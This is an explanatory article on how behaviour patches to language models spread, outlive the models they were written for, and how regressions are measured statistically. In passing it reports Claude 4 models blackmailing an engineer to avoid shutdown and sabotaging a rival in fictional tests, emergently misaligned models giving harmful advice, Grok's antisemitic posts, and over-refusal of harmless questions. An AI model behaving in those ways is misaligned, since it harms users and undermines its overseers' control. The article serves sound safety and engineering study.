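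In Llama 2, an old model with seven billion weights, *h* was more similar to the direction for refusing the harmless questions than to the direction for answering them. Each safety example, though correctly labeled, therefore tended to push the model toward refusing those questions too.

The order of patches can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models both to decline questions they couldn't answer and to refuse unsafe ones. Teaching the safety refusals first could make a model refuse much more broadly, so the main experiments taught the knowledge refusals first, which preserved more of the models' usefulness.

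### Narrow training that changes a model's character

The most extreme examples of spread come from training on bad behavior. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on insecure code, it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as advising users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) have since tested the effect more systematically in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight models on each of thirteen narrow datasets known to cause it, then measured eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. They left out items from the same subject area as the training data and checked that the models had not simply become less capable. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same requests with good answers, and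 these models showed almost no increase in misbehavior.

That result is reassuring about ordinary patches, since developers normally train on answers they consider good. It also shows that a narrow subject doesn't cause the effect by itself, and that the content of the answers and the intent they imply matter too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from the original study in which most of the broad misbehavior disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course.

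One explanation is that the model already contains something like a malicious character, learned from its pretraining text, and that bad examples strengthen it. The persona study found a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that seemed to represent such a character. Blocking those directions during training reduced broad misbehavior from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not received the narrow training produced misbehavior in up to 45.4% of cases. But blocking the same directions in the weight updates made almost no difference. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled, because researchers have supported competing explanations with different models and datasets.

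*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow training. The training shifted that activity in fairly similar ways for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts, which fits the idea that the model learns something more general than the task.

Anthropic worries that well-meant rules could also change a model's character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even in unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person. Claude might conclude that it puts protecting itself ahead of helping the person it is talking to, and that self-image could affect conversations about other subjects. Partly for this reason, Anthropic prefers to cultivate judgment, keep firm rules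 few and explain them. It accepts that firm rules are more predictable and still uses them where mistakes would be severe.

Askell and colleagues present this as their current understanding and report no experiment on the professional-help rule. The persona studies make the general mechanism more plausible, but they mostly used examples of bad advice or bad code. A rule that is slightly too rigid might have a much weaker effect or none.

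### Patches that spread too little

Developers sometimes want a patch to spread. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI wrote realistic situations from fields such as health and education to train traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. The company reports that reinforcement learning on these traits improved behavior well beyond the training tasks.

Other patches stay too narrow. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts told the model to answer "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without that instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had learned to admit it didn't know only when told to.

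In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a rival's work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Its average failure rate on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

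A very different dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this data achieved the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of the near-copies with reasons. The resulting model also did better on a broader check of its behavior, which supports Anthropic's preference for explaining rules. However, most of the gain came from a final rewrite that brought the answers closer to the constitution. When the researchers skipped it, the failure rate rose to 19%.

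Training on near-copies of a test can also hide the underlying problem. Anthropic trained two released models on near-copies of a blackmail test, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. In situations far from its training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the near-copies. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

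## How patches outlive the model they were written for

Developers write a prompt rule to correct the habits of the model they are using at the time. They replace the model every few months but often keep the prompt, so the rule then applies to a model with different habits. The new model may not need the rule, may follow it too closely, or may react to it in a way the old model never did.

### A "be brief" rule on two models

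Suppose a company wants its assistant to answer customers in about 150 words. The model writes 300, so a developer adds "Be brief" to the prompt, which halves the length. A year later the company switches to a model that writes 150 words by default, but nobody removes the instruction.

| Model | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 300 words | 150 words |
| New model, if the rule shortens answers as much as before | 150 words | 75 words |
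| New model, if it also obeys the rule more strictly | 150 words | 45 words |

If a model writes *d* words by default and the rule multiplies that by *m*, the answer has *dm* words. The change of model therefore multiplies the length by

$$\frac{d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{m_{\text{new}}}{m_{\text{old}}} = \frac{150}{300} \times \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.3$$

The new model pads less and follows instructions more closely. Both are improvements, but combined with the old rule to shorten answers, they cut the answer to 45 words, 30% of the intended length. An answer that short may leave out a warning or a step. The developer who gets the complaint has little reason to suspect a rule that worked for a year, and may add another one asking for complete answers, which leaves the prompt with two unnecessary patches. "Answer in about 150 words" would probably have worked better with the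 new model, because its meaning doesn't depend on how much the model writes by default.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the latest Claude models are generally less wordy than earlier ones, but Opus 5 writes longer answers by default. Fable 5.1 writes fewer progress updates during long tasks, and users may see none for minutes at a time. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that some earlier models reported on their work so often that developers added lines such as "hold all findings for the final response" to their prompts. Anthropic recommends deleting these lines before adding any that ask for more updates.

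### Old rules on newer models

A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make Fable 5's output worse. Provencher's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* describes similar problems with an OpenAI model.

| Old instruction | Why developers added it | What can happen on a newer model | Source |
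|---|---|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" | The model neglected its tools | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often | Anthropic |
| Check your answer before finishing | Checking caught errors | Claude Opus 5 checks too much, which takes time and money | Anthropic |
| Avoid bullets and bold | The model overused them | Claude Fable 5.1 leaves out structure that the content needs | Anthropic |
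| Explain your reasoning in the answer | The developer wanted to see the reasoning | Claude Fable 5 may refuse, and an older model may answer instead | Anthropic |
| Run the tests | The model didn't always check its work | GPT-6 Astra runs tests that the task doesn't need | Provencher |
| Ask before acting | The model did things without permission | GPT-6 Astra stops where the user would have let it continue | Provencher |

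In most of these cases, the model does too much of what the rule asks. The refusal instead comes from a safeguard in Fable 5 against people extracting its reasoning. A line that was harmless on earlier models can now trigger that safeguard.

Breunig suspects that smarter models don't simply work around a bad skill because labs have trained them to follow instructions more closely, including instructions that no longer make sense. He mentions a reviewer, Mike Taylor, whose skill for making slides gave terrible results on Fable and much better ones after Taylor deleted a good part of it. Breunig also thinks Fable 5 writes badly partly because its system prompt discouraged bullets without giving a reason. The model followed the rule by packing curt points into dense paragraphs that still read like lists. The Fable 5.1 prompt loosens the rule and explains when formatting feels out of place. This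 evidence is one anecdote and one reader's opinion, though both fit what Anthropic tells its customers.

A rule that a developer should delete for one company's model may be worth adding for another's. Fable 5.1 tends to format too little, but GPT-6 Astra often uses lists and tables, so OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* supplies a new instruction to write in paragraphs. A business that offers its customers both models probably needs two versions of its prompt.

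Anthropic says in its guide that prompts written for Fable 5 should work well on Fable 5.1 without changes. But the guide also lists sixteen things developers may need to adjust for, including unfinished tasks and denser prose.

### Customers who depend on a habit

When a company trains a bad habit out of its model, it doesn't know how many customers have already corrected for that habit in their own prompts. If the next version of Claude writes shorter answers, customers with a "be brief" rule may get answers that are too short. This is a correction cascade spread across different companies, so no single team can see all of it.

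Other customers rely on the habit itself. Suppose a business shows its users the model's notes between steps as progress messages. When a new version writes fewer notes, the screen stays blank. The model's developer did not know that anyone needed the notes, which makes the business an undeclared consumer in Sculley and colleagues' sense.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports an early example from a comparison of the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. When the prompt asked for code only, the share of answers that would run unchanged fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. One reason was that the June version put formatting marks around its code. The marks would hardly matter to someone reading the answer in a chat window, but they would crash a program that ran the answer directly.

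Sometimes a developer's patch fails obviously. Developers used to be able to write the first words of Claude's answer themselves, and some did so to skip introductions or get around unnecessary refusals. Anthropic explains that models from Claude 4.6 onward reject such requests with an error, so the developer finds out on the first attempt. A change in the model's behavior produces no error, so the developer may learn of it only from their own customers.

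Shared instructions create the same dependence between colleagues. Provencher points out that a skill stored with a project's code also steers other contributors' agents, which may run on different models. Guidance that helps OpenAI's Sol or Luna may hinder GPT-6 Astra, but deleting it to suit Astra could make a colleague's agent perform worse.

### How firmly prompts tie organizations to old models

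Breunig warns that fixes tie an application to one model, and gives the example of a team that stays with GPT-4o and hopes its provider won't withdraw it. He cites figures from Datadog, a monitoring software company, showing that GPT-4o was still the most-used model in the traffic Datadog observed in March 2026. Several large providers also told him that models of about that age can account for more than half of all calls.

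Those figures show that old models remain popular, but they don't show why. A company may keep GPT-4o because it is good enough for the job, or because nobody has had time to replace it. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that teams are quick to test new models and slow to retire ones already in production. It adds that the same prompts can give different results on different models, so each extra model needs its own evaluation.

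Breunig's other source is a Berkeley-led study, which he says found that enterprises stay on older models because newer ones break their agents. The study's evidence for this is weaker than he suggests. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Most of their survey figures come from 86 systems in production or in a pilot phase. They write that prompts, evaluations and the software around an agent "lock onto specific model behaviors", and that some teams have to run an old model alongside a new one. But they give only one team as an example and don't count the others.

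In the same survey, 59% of deployed systems used more than one model, though only 22 respondents answered that question. This figure doesn't measure how many organizations are stuck on an old model, because many teams combine models for ordinary reasons, such as sending easy tasks to a cheaper one.

Other results from the study make Breunig's argument more plausible:

- In the survey, 79% of deployed systems had prompts that people wrote by hand, either alone or with a language model's help.
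- Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use, which makes it slow to find out which old rules a new model still needs.
- Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, which the provider can withdraw.

However, Pan and colleagues also found that teams often preferred prompts to additional training. Fourteen of the 20 did no additional training. Interviewees said that models they had trained themselves break when the underlying version changes and are expensive to retrain. A prompt patch may be tied to one model's behavior, but a developer can at least paste it into the next model and test it.

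The sample limits how far these results extend. Many participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers say their findings describe practices and do not estimate how common each one is.

### What the model companies advise

OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend cutting old prompts when moving to a new model. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that OpenAI advised developers to start again with the smallest prompt that does the job, then adjust tool descriptions, output format and other settings using representative examples. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that older models needed more help to stay on track, and that the same help can distract GPT-5.5, narrow the solutions it considers or make its answers mechanical.

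OpenAI strongly recommends auditing skills, AGENTS.md files and anything else GPT-6 Astra can read, because it is more sensitive to instructions in them. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill can make the model stop work early. OpenAI suggests telling it to name the file and quote the instruction whenever a skill makes it pause. This could help a developer find an old rule quickly, although a model's explanation of its behavior isn't always right.

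In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One deleted rule was to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew this was wrong for some complicated code but accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments. In the new prompt, Anthropic asks the agent to match the surrounding code.

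This is good evidence that much of a prompt can become unnecessary when the model changes, but weaker evidence that all the deleted rules were safe to remove. Shihipar explains that some of the old guidance was meant to prevent worst cases, such as deleting files, but he gives no results for those. If such failures are rare, an ordinary evaluation could easily miss them, since ruling out a rare failure can take tens of thousands of conversations.

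Starting again from a minimal prompt carries the same risk. The developer removes rules that the new model doesn't need, but also removes rules for rare cases. The model may still need those, and a few representative examples won't show that it does.

The guides also recommend new patches. To stop Fable 5.1 from ending its turn too early, Anthropic supplies a long passage that begins by telling the model the user isn't watching. Developers should keep the opening sentence as written because much of the effect comes from it. Anthropic warns that the passage may also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

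Anthropic publishes at least four versions of a passage on children's medicine doses and asks developers to copy the one for their model exactly. All of them direct the model to the product's label, but one also covers users who mention emotional distress, and another forbids stating any amount from memory. If the wording matters this much, a team that changes models also has to replace the passage, or its prompt will contain a patch on drug doses written for a different model.

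### Dead instructions that come back

Developers can stop using an instruction without deleting it from their software. In July 2025, two months after the unreviewed change to Grok's prompt, xAI blamed such leftover instructions for a much worse failure, in which Grok's account on the social network X posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI changed what it called an upstream code path for the Grok account. According to xAI, the change unexpectedly brought back deprecated instructions about how to interpret users' posts. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies.

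By removing lines and comparing the results, xAI identified three as responsible:

- One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply.
- A third asked it to reply like a human, be engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. The second line is harmless under a friendly post but not under a hateful one. xAI removed the deprecated code, reorganized the system and published the new system prompt.

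This explanation comes from xAI, and outsiders could check only part of it because they could read the new prompt but not the code that had brought the old lines back. xAI's statement doesn't include the rates of bad replies with and without each line, so outsiders can't tell whether one line was enough to cause them or all three were needed. It also omits when xAI wrote the lines and for which model. The lines fit the definition of dead instructions, but it isn't clear that they had ever worked well on an earlier version of Grok.

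The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse. It says xAI discloses little about Grok's training data or alignment methods, and blames Elon Musk's efforts to give the model his political views. The revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them with evidence. The two accounts can both be true, because the old lines may have triggered the replies, as xAI says, while a model with different training might have ignored them.

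If xAI's account is right, the prompt-change reviews it had promised in May might not have prevented the failure, because this change was in code that determined which instructions Grok received.

The trading firm Knight Capital made a similar mistake on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and described what happened in a 2013 order. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the software that sent its orders to the market. In 2005 it moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function afterward.

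In 2012, Knight Capital reused the switch for Power Peg, an old trading function, to turn on a new feature. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, so on that server the switch turned on Power Peg instead. Power Peg kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

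In both cases, a change made for another purpose reactivated something the company had stopped using. At Knight, the old function had also become more dangerous while idle, because engineers had changed the code around it. An idle instruction can become more dangerous in the same way when the developer replaces the model.

Knight's attempted repair made matters worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the switch then turned on Power Peg on those servers too. A developer who restores an old prompt in an emergency takes a similar risk, because that prompt may contain rules written for a model the company no longer runs.

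## Finding out whether a patch broke something else

A developer can rerun the conversation that went wrong to check that a patch fixed it, but has to test behavior that used to work to find out whether the patch broke something else. An average score is a poor guide to this because improvements in some cases can offset failures in others.

### Counting the cases that got worse

Suppose a team runs the same 1,000 test cases before and after a patch.

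| | Passes after the patch | Fails after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 750 | 50 |
| Failed before | 70 | 130 |

The score rises from 80% to 82%, yet 50 cases that used to pass now fail. Each of these is a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is their share of all cases:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{cases that passed before and fail now}}{\text{all cases}} = \frac{50}{1000} = 5\%$$

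The change in the score is the rate of positive flips minus the rate of negative flips, here 7% − 5%, or two points. On 1,000 tasks, the same rise could come from 20 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 200 positive and 180 negative. Customers whose tasks are among the negative flips only notice that the product got worse.

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers. They compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy alone is right on half of those images, replacing one copy with the other causes 5.2% negative flips and leaves the accuracy unchanged.

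Xie, Lai and colleagues found the same problem in language tasks in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). When they trained BERT, an early language model, to classify sentences, changing only the random seed caused negative flip rates of 2.3% to 4.2% on four tasks. On one of those tasks, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but caused 2.8% negative flips, eight times the gain. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that regressions accounted for as many as three in ten of a new model's errors.

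*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) applied the measure to larger language models. When the researchers replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 and trained both for the same multiple-choice test, accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers flipped from right to wrong. An extra round of training that drew on the old model's predictions cut those flips by about 40%. The researchers also extended the measure to written answers such as summaries, which are rarely just right or wrong. They scored each summary against a reference and counted every drop in score. The average score rose slightly, but 49% of the summaries scored lower than before. That count includes trivial drops, so developers who grade answers this way should also check the size of the drops.

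Developers could do much less testing if they could predict which cases will flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried several signals, such as the model's confidence and how far its word probabilities had moved, on six updates of small open models. No signal was best everywhere. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions' probabilities more often helped for harder mathematics and for programming. Their flip rate is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because they divide by the number of cases the old model got right. In the example above, that gives 50 out of 800, or 6.25%.

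These studies mostly concern new models rather than patches, and Sheng and Lu leave changes to system prompts for future work. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) comes closest to studying a patch. It adds one behavior to a finished model, declining to answer unanswerable questions, and limits how many previously correct answers the model may lose as a result. A developer could set the same kind of limit for any patch.

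### The length limit in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, one of them a behavior patch.

The patch was for a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write a great deal. This helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the model, Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, so the company released the patch with the model on April 16.

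During the investigation, Anthropic ran more ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure what each one did. This time it used a broader set of evaluations, and one showed that the length limit had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic had applied the patch to both models, although it was written for a habit of Opus 4.7. On April 20, the company removed the two sentences that set the limit.

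| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten long waits | March 4 to April 7 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour's pause, to make resuming faster | March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell |

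The other two changes made the diagnosis harder. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but at first it could not tell them from the normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The company had already fixed the other two changes by the time the length limit went out, but a new complaint in mid-April could still easily have looked like another report of the earlier problems.

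The deletion bug was also a case of masking, because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One tested how messages queue and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays its reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. The bug had already passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff.

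The evidence against the length limit is good but incomplete. Anthropic does not name the evaluation, give its size, or say whether 3% means percentage points. It also does not report how many lines and evaluations it tried, and testing many of them will produce some drops by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed a similar drop. Anthropic also blames the limit "in combination with other prompt changes", so the limit might have done less harm in a different prompt.

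Reports from outside the company support the general picture more than this particular finding. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first toward editing first. These symptoms match, but they don't distinguish the effects of the three causes. InfoQ also mentions a Reddit user who said that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after their announced removal, and that the output improved after the user wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ treats this as confirming the diagnosis, but the script countered several habits at once, and one user's impression is weak evidence.

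Anthropic has since tightened its procedures:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will keep testing what each line does.
- New tools make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Its instructions for working on the code now require that a change meant for one model reach only that model.
- Changes that might make the model less capable will get a trial period, a wider set of tests and a gradual release.
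- More of its staff will use the exact version that the public gets.

### How many cases a test needs

A fall of three points is easy to miss. Suppose a patch lowers the true pass rate from 80% to 77%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level). In the standard sample-size formula, these two choices contribute a factor of (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

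If the team tests each version on a different random set of cases, each set needs

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.77 \times 0.23}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

A paired test, which runs both versions on the same cases, usually needs far fewer, because a hard case is hard for both. What matters then is the share of cases that change outcome, *d*, and the net fall, δ:

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

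If a patch changes the result on 9% of cases, 6% from pass to fail and 3% from fail to pass, the team needs about 780 cases to detect the net fall of 3 percentage points in the pass rate. The number grows quickly when more cases change or the fall is smaller.

| Cases that change outcome | To detect a 3-point fall | To detect a 1-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 3,900 |
| 9% | 780 | 7,100 |
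| 20% | 1,740 | 15,700 |

Ordinary sample-size calculators make it easy to run too few cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares five formulas and tools on an example that needs 1,028 cases. Three of them lead to 515 if the user takes the result for unpaired data and applies the usual correction for pairing. A team that did this would run about half the cases it needs and miss real regressions more often than it expects.

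Only the cases whose outcome changed help to decide which version is better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test (1947). If a patch makes no overall difference, each changed case is as likely to have improved as to have worsened. In the opening example, 120 cases changed, 70 for the better and 50 for the worse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the two-point rise may not be real. With more than 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues could detect a fall as small as 0.3 points.

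They also suggest dropping cases that are unlikely to change. They ran one model ten times on a set of 12,032 questions and removed those that it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the set but kept 86% of the flips caused by one technical modification of the model and 89% of those caused by another. The shortcut is riskier for behavior patches because a new rule can make a model fail a case that it had always passed, such as a harmless question that it now refuses. A developer using the shortcut would have removed that case.

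All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Ten rewordings of one complaint provide less information than ten different complaints. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the margin of error on one reading test was about three times as large when the calculation accounted for questions that shared a passage. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, such a test would need about nine times as many to be as precise as one with independent questions.

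### When the same model gives different answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next even when nothing has changed. If the model passes a case with probability *p*, the chance of such a negative flip is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25% for a borderline case with *p* = 50%. If a developer ran the same version twice on 200 such cases, the test would show about 50 negative flips, as many as in the opening example.

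Reducing the model's randomness does not remove the problem. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely word. But when Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model at this setting, tiny rounding differences still flipped 1.31% of outcomes. Different hardware or software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature for a test, because the team would be testing a model that behaves differently from the one its customers use.

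Randomness also reduces the benefit of pairing. In the extreme case, every test case has the same 80% chance of passing before the patch and 77% after it. About 34% of cases then change outcome, and the paired test needs 2,900 cases, as many as the unpaired test.

The remedy is to sample several answers per case and average them. With *K* answers from each version, Miller's formula for the number of cases becomes

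$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{\delta^2}$$

where σ² measures how much a version's answers to one case vary, and ω² how much the true difference between the versions varies from case to case. More answers reduce only the σ² terms. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that a difference must reach about 11 points to count as significant in an unpaired test with single answers. Pairing and averaging together bring that down to between 2 and 4 points. If new cases are easy to write, though, the formula favors using the same number of answers on more cases, which shrinks all the terms.

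Collecting several answers to each question also shows which cases really changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each answer 2,000 questions ten times. The average score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, with 11.0% of questions reliably improving and 10.3% reliably getting worse. A comparison based on one answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it reported were noise. A developer who reviews negative flips from a single run will therefore waste some time on cases that never changed.

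A sensible first step is to test the old version against itself, which shows how many flips to expect by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. It also uses equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a threshold set in advance, rather than treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. A report of "no regressions", like the one Anthropic had before it released the length limit, would be more reassuring if it stated how large a regression the data ruled out.

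### Removing one line at a time

The simplest way to find out what each line of a prompt does is leave-one-out ablation. The developer tests the full prompt, then tests it once for each line with only that line removed. A 20-line prompt therefore needs 21 versions, and at 780 cases per version, that is about 16,400 answers. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 20 comparisons at 5%, the team needs a stricter threshold for each one, which raises the number of cases per version to about 1,480.

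Masking can make this method fail, most simply when two lines duplicate each other. Suppose lines B and C are both instructions not to end an answer by offering more help. Either line alone cuts such offers from 40% of answers to 5%.

| Lines in the prompt | Answers with a closing offer |
|---|---|
| B and C | 5% |
| B only | 5% |
| C only | 5% |
| Neither | 40% |

Removing either B or C alone changes nothing, but a developer who concludes that both are useless and deletes them will see the rate jump to 40%. Real prompts contain duplicates, as Mason found in Claude Code's. It is safer to delete one line at a time and retest the remaining lines against the shorter prompt.

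### Testing combinations of lines

Testing every combination is as impractical for prompt lines as it is for switches in code. Twenty lines can be combined into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 prompts, and running 780 cases on each would require more than 800 million answers. Statisticians and software testers have long used designs that test only a small fraction of the combinations, but these designs miss some interactions.

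One option is to remove each single line and each pair of lines in turn. With 20 lines there are 190 pairs, so the test needs 211 prompts, counting the original. It would reveal that B and C duplicate each other, but not that a rule appears three times, because removing any two copies leaves the third.

Software testers often use a much smaller pairwise design. For any two lines, it requires only that some prompt contains both, some prompt contains neither, and each line appears somewhere without the other. Eight prompts are enough for 20 lines. The first contains none of the lines, and each line appears in a different set of four of the other seven. Any two of these sets overlap, because two separate sets of four would need eight prompts, and neither set contains the other, because they are different sets of the same size. The design suits failures that happen every time two settings are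 combined, such as a crash. It is much less useful for detecting a rise in failure rate from 5% to 8%, because each of the eight prompts differs from the others in many lines at once.

In a group test, the developer removes related lines together, such as every line about length. If nothing gets worse, the whole group may be unnecessary. If something does, the developer splits the group in half, tests each half, and keeps halving the one responsible. Finding a single responsible line among 20 takes about five rounds. Group tests catch duplicates if all the copies are in the same group. But if a group contains one helpful line and one harmful line, their effects can cancel out and make the group seem to have no effect.

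A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection of combinations, so that every answer provides information about every line. Take a third line, A, which has no effect on closing offers. Four of the eight possible prompts are enough to estimate one effect for each line:

| Prompt | A | B | C | Closing offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In | Out | Out | 40% |
| 2 | Out | In | Out | 5% |
| 3 | Out | Out | In | 5% |
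| 4 | In | In | In | 5% |

The effect of a line is the average rate with it minus the average rate without it. For B that is 5% − 22.5% = −17.5 points, and C gives the same result. The design therefore shows that both B and C matter, which leave-one-out ablation missed. But it also gives A an effect of 22.5% − 5% = +17.5 points, although A does nothing. The two prompts with A contain either both of the other lines or neither, while the two without A contain exactly one, so the apparent effect of A is the interaction between B and C.

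Statisticians call this aliasing. Adding the mirror image of each prompt, with every line switched the other way, removes it here. A's average is then 13.75% both with and without the line. A standard design for 20 lines needs 24 prompts. Adding the mirror images brings the total to 48 and keeps the effects of single lines separate from those of pairs. Several pairs can still share one estimate, so the developer may have to run a few extra prompts to find out which pair is responsible.

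Factorial designs also have a practical drawback, which is that a typical test prompt is missing about half the lines, so a model may behave differently than it does with the prompt customers get. A team could use the design to find suspicious lines, then confirm each result by changing only those lines in the full prompt. In its account of its ablations, Anthropic mentions the effect of each line but no tests of combinations, even though it thinks the length limit did harm in combination with other changes.

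### What a fixed test set misses

Most teams will start with a fixed set of test cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small set that covers the product's main uses and past failures and runs automatically whenever the model or the prompt changes. A new answer fails if it breaks a requirement, for example by introducing a factual error or weakening a refusal, but it need not match the old answer word for word.

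The team also has to decide how to group the results. Suppose 40 of 1,000 cases concern refunds, and a patch lowers their pass rate from 90% to 60%. That is only 12 cases, so the overall score falls by 1.2 points, which nobody would notice. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, argue for testing groups of related cases, because a single failure reveals too little and the overall score is too coarse. They built a system that forms such groups for agents that fix software bugs. After a change to the prompt or model, it runs a few cases from each group and predicts which groups are most likely to have got worse. Its predictions were better than a random order, which helps a team that cannot rerun everything. Grouping does not add cases to a small group, so a team that cares about refunds may have to write more of them.

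A fixed set of tests doesn't cover failures that developers didn't think of, which is how OpenAI's launch tests missed flattery. The tests may also never put the product in the state where a failure occurs. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and few automated tests wait that long. If developers keep rewording a patch until it passes the tests, they may fit it to those particular cases.

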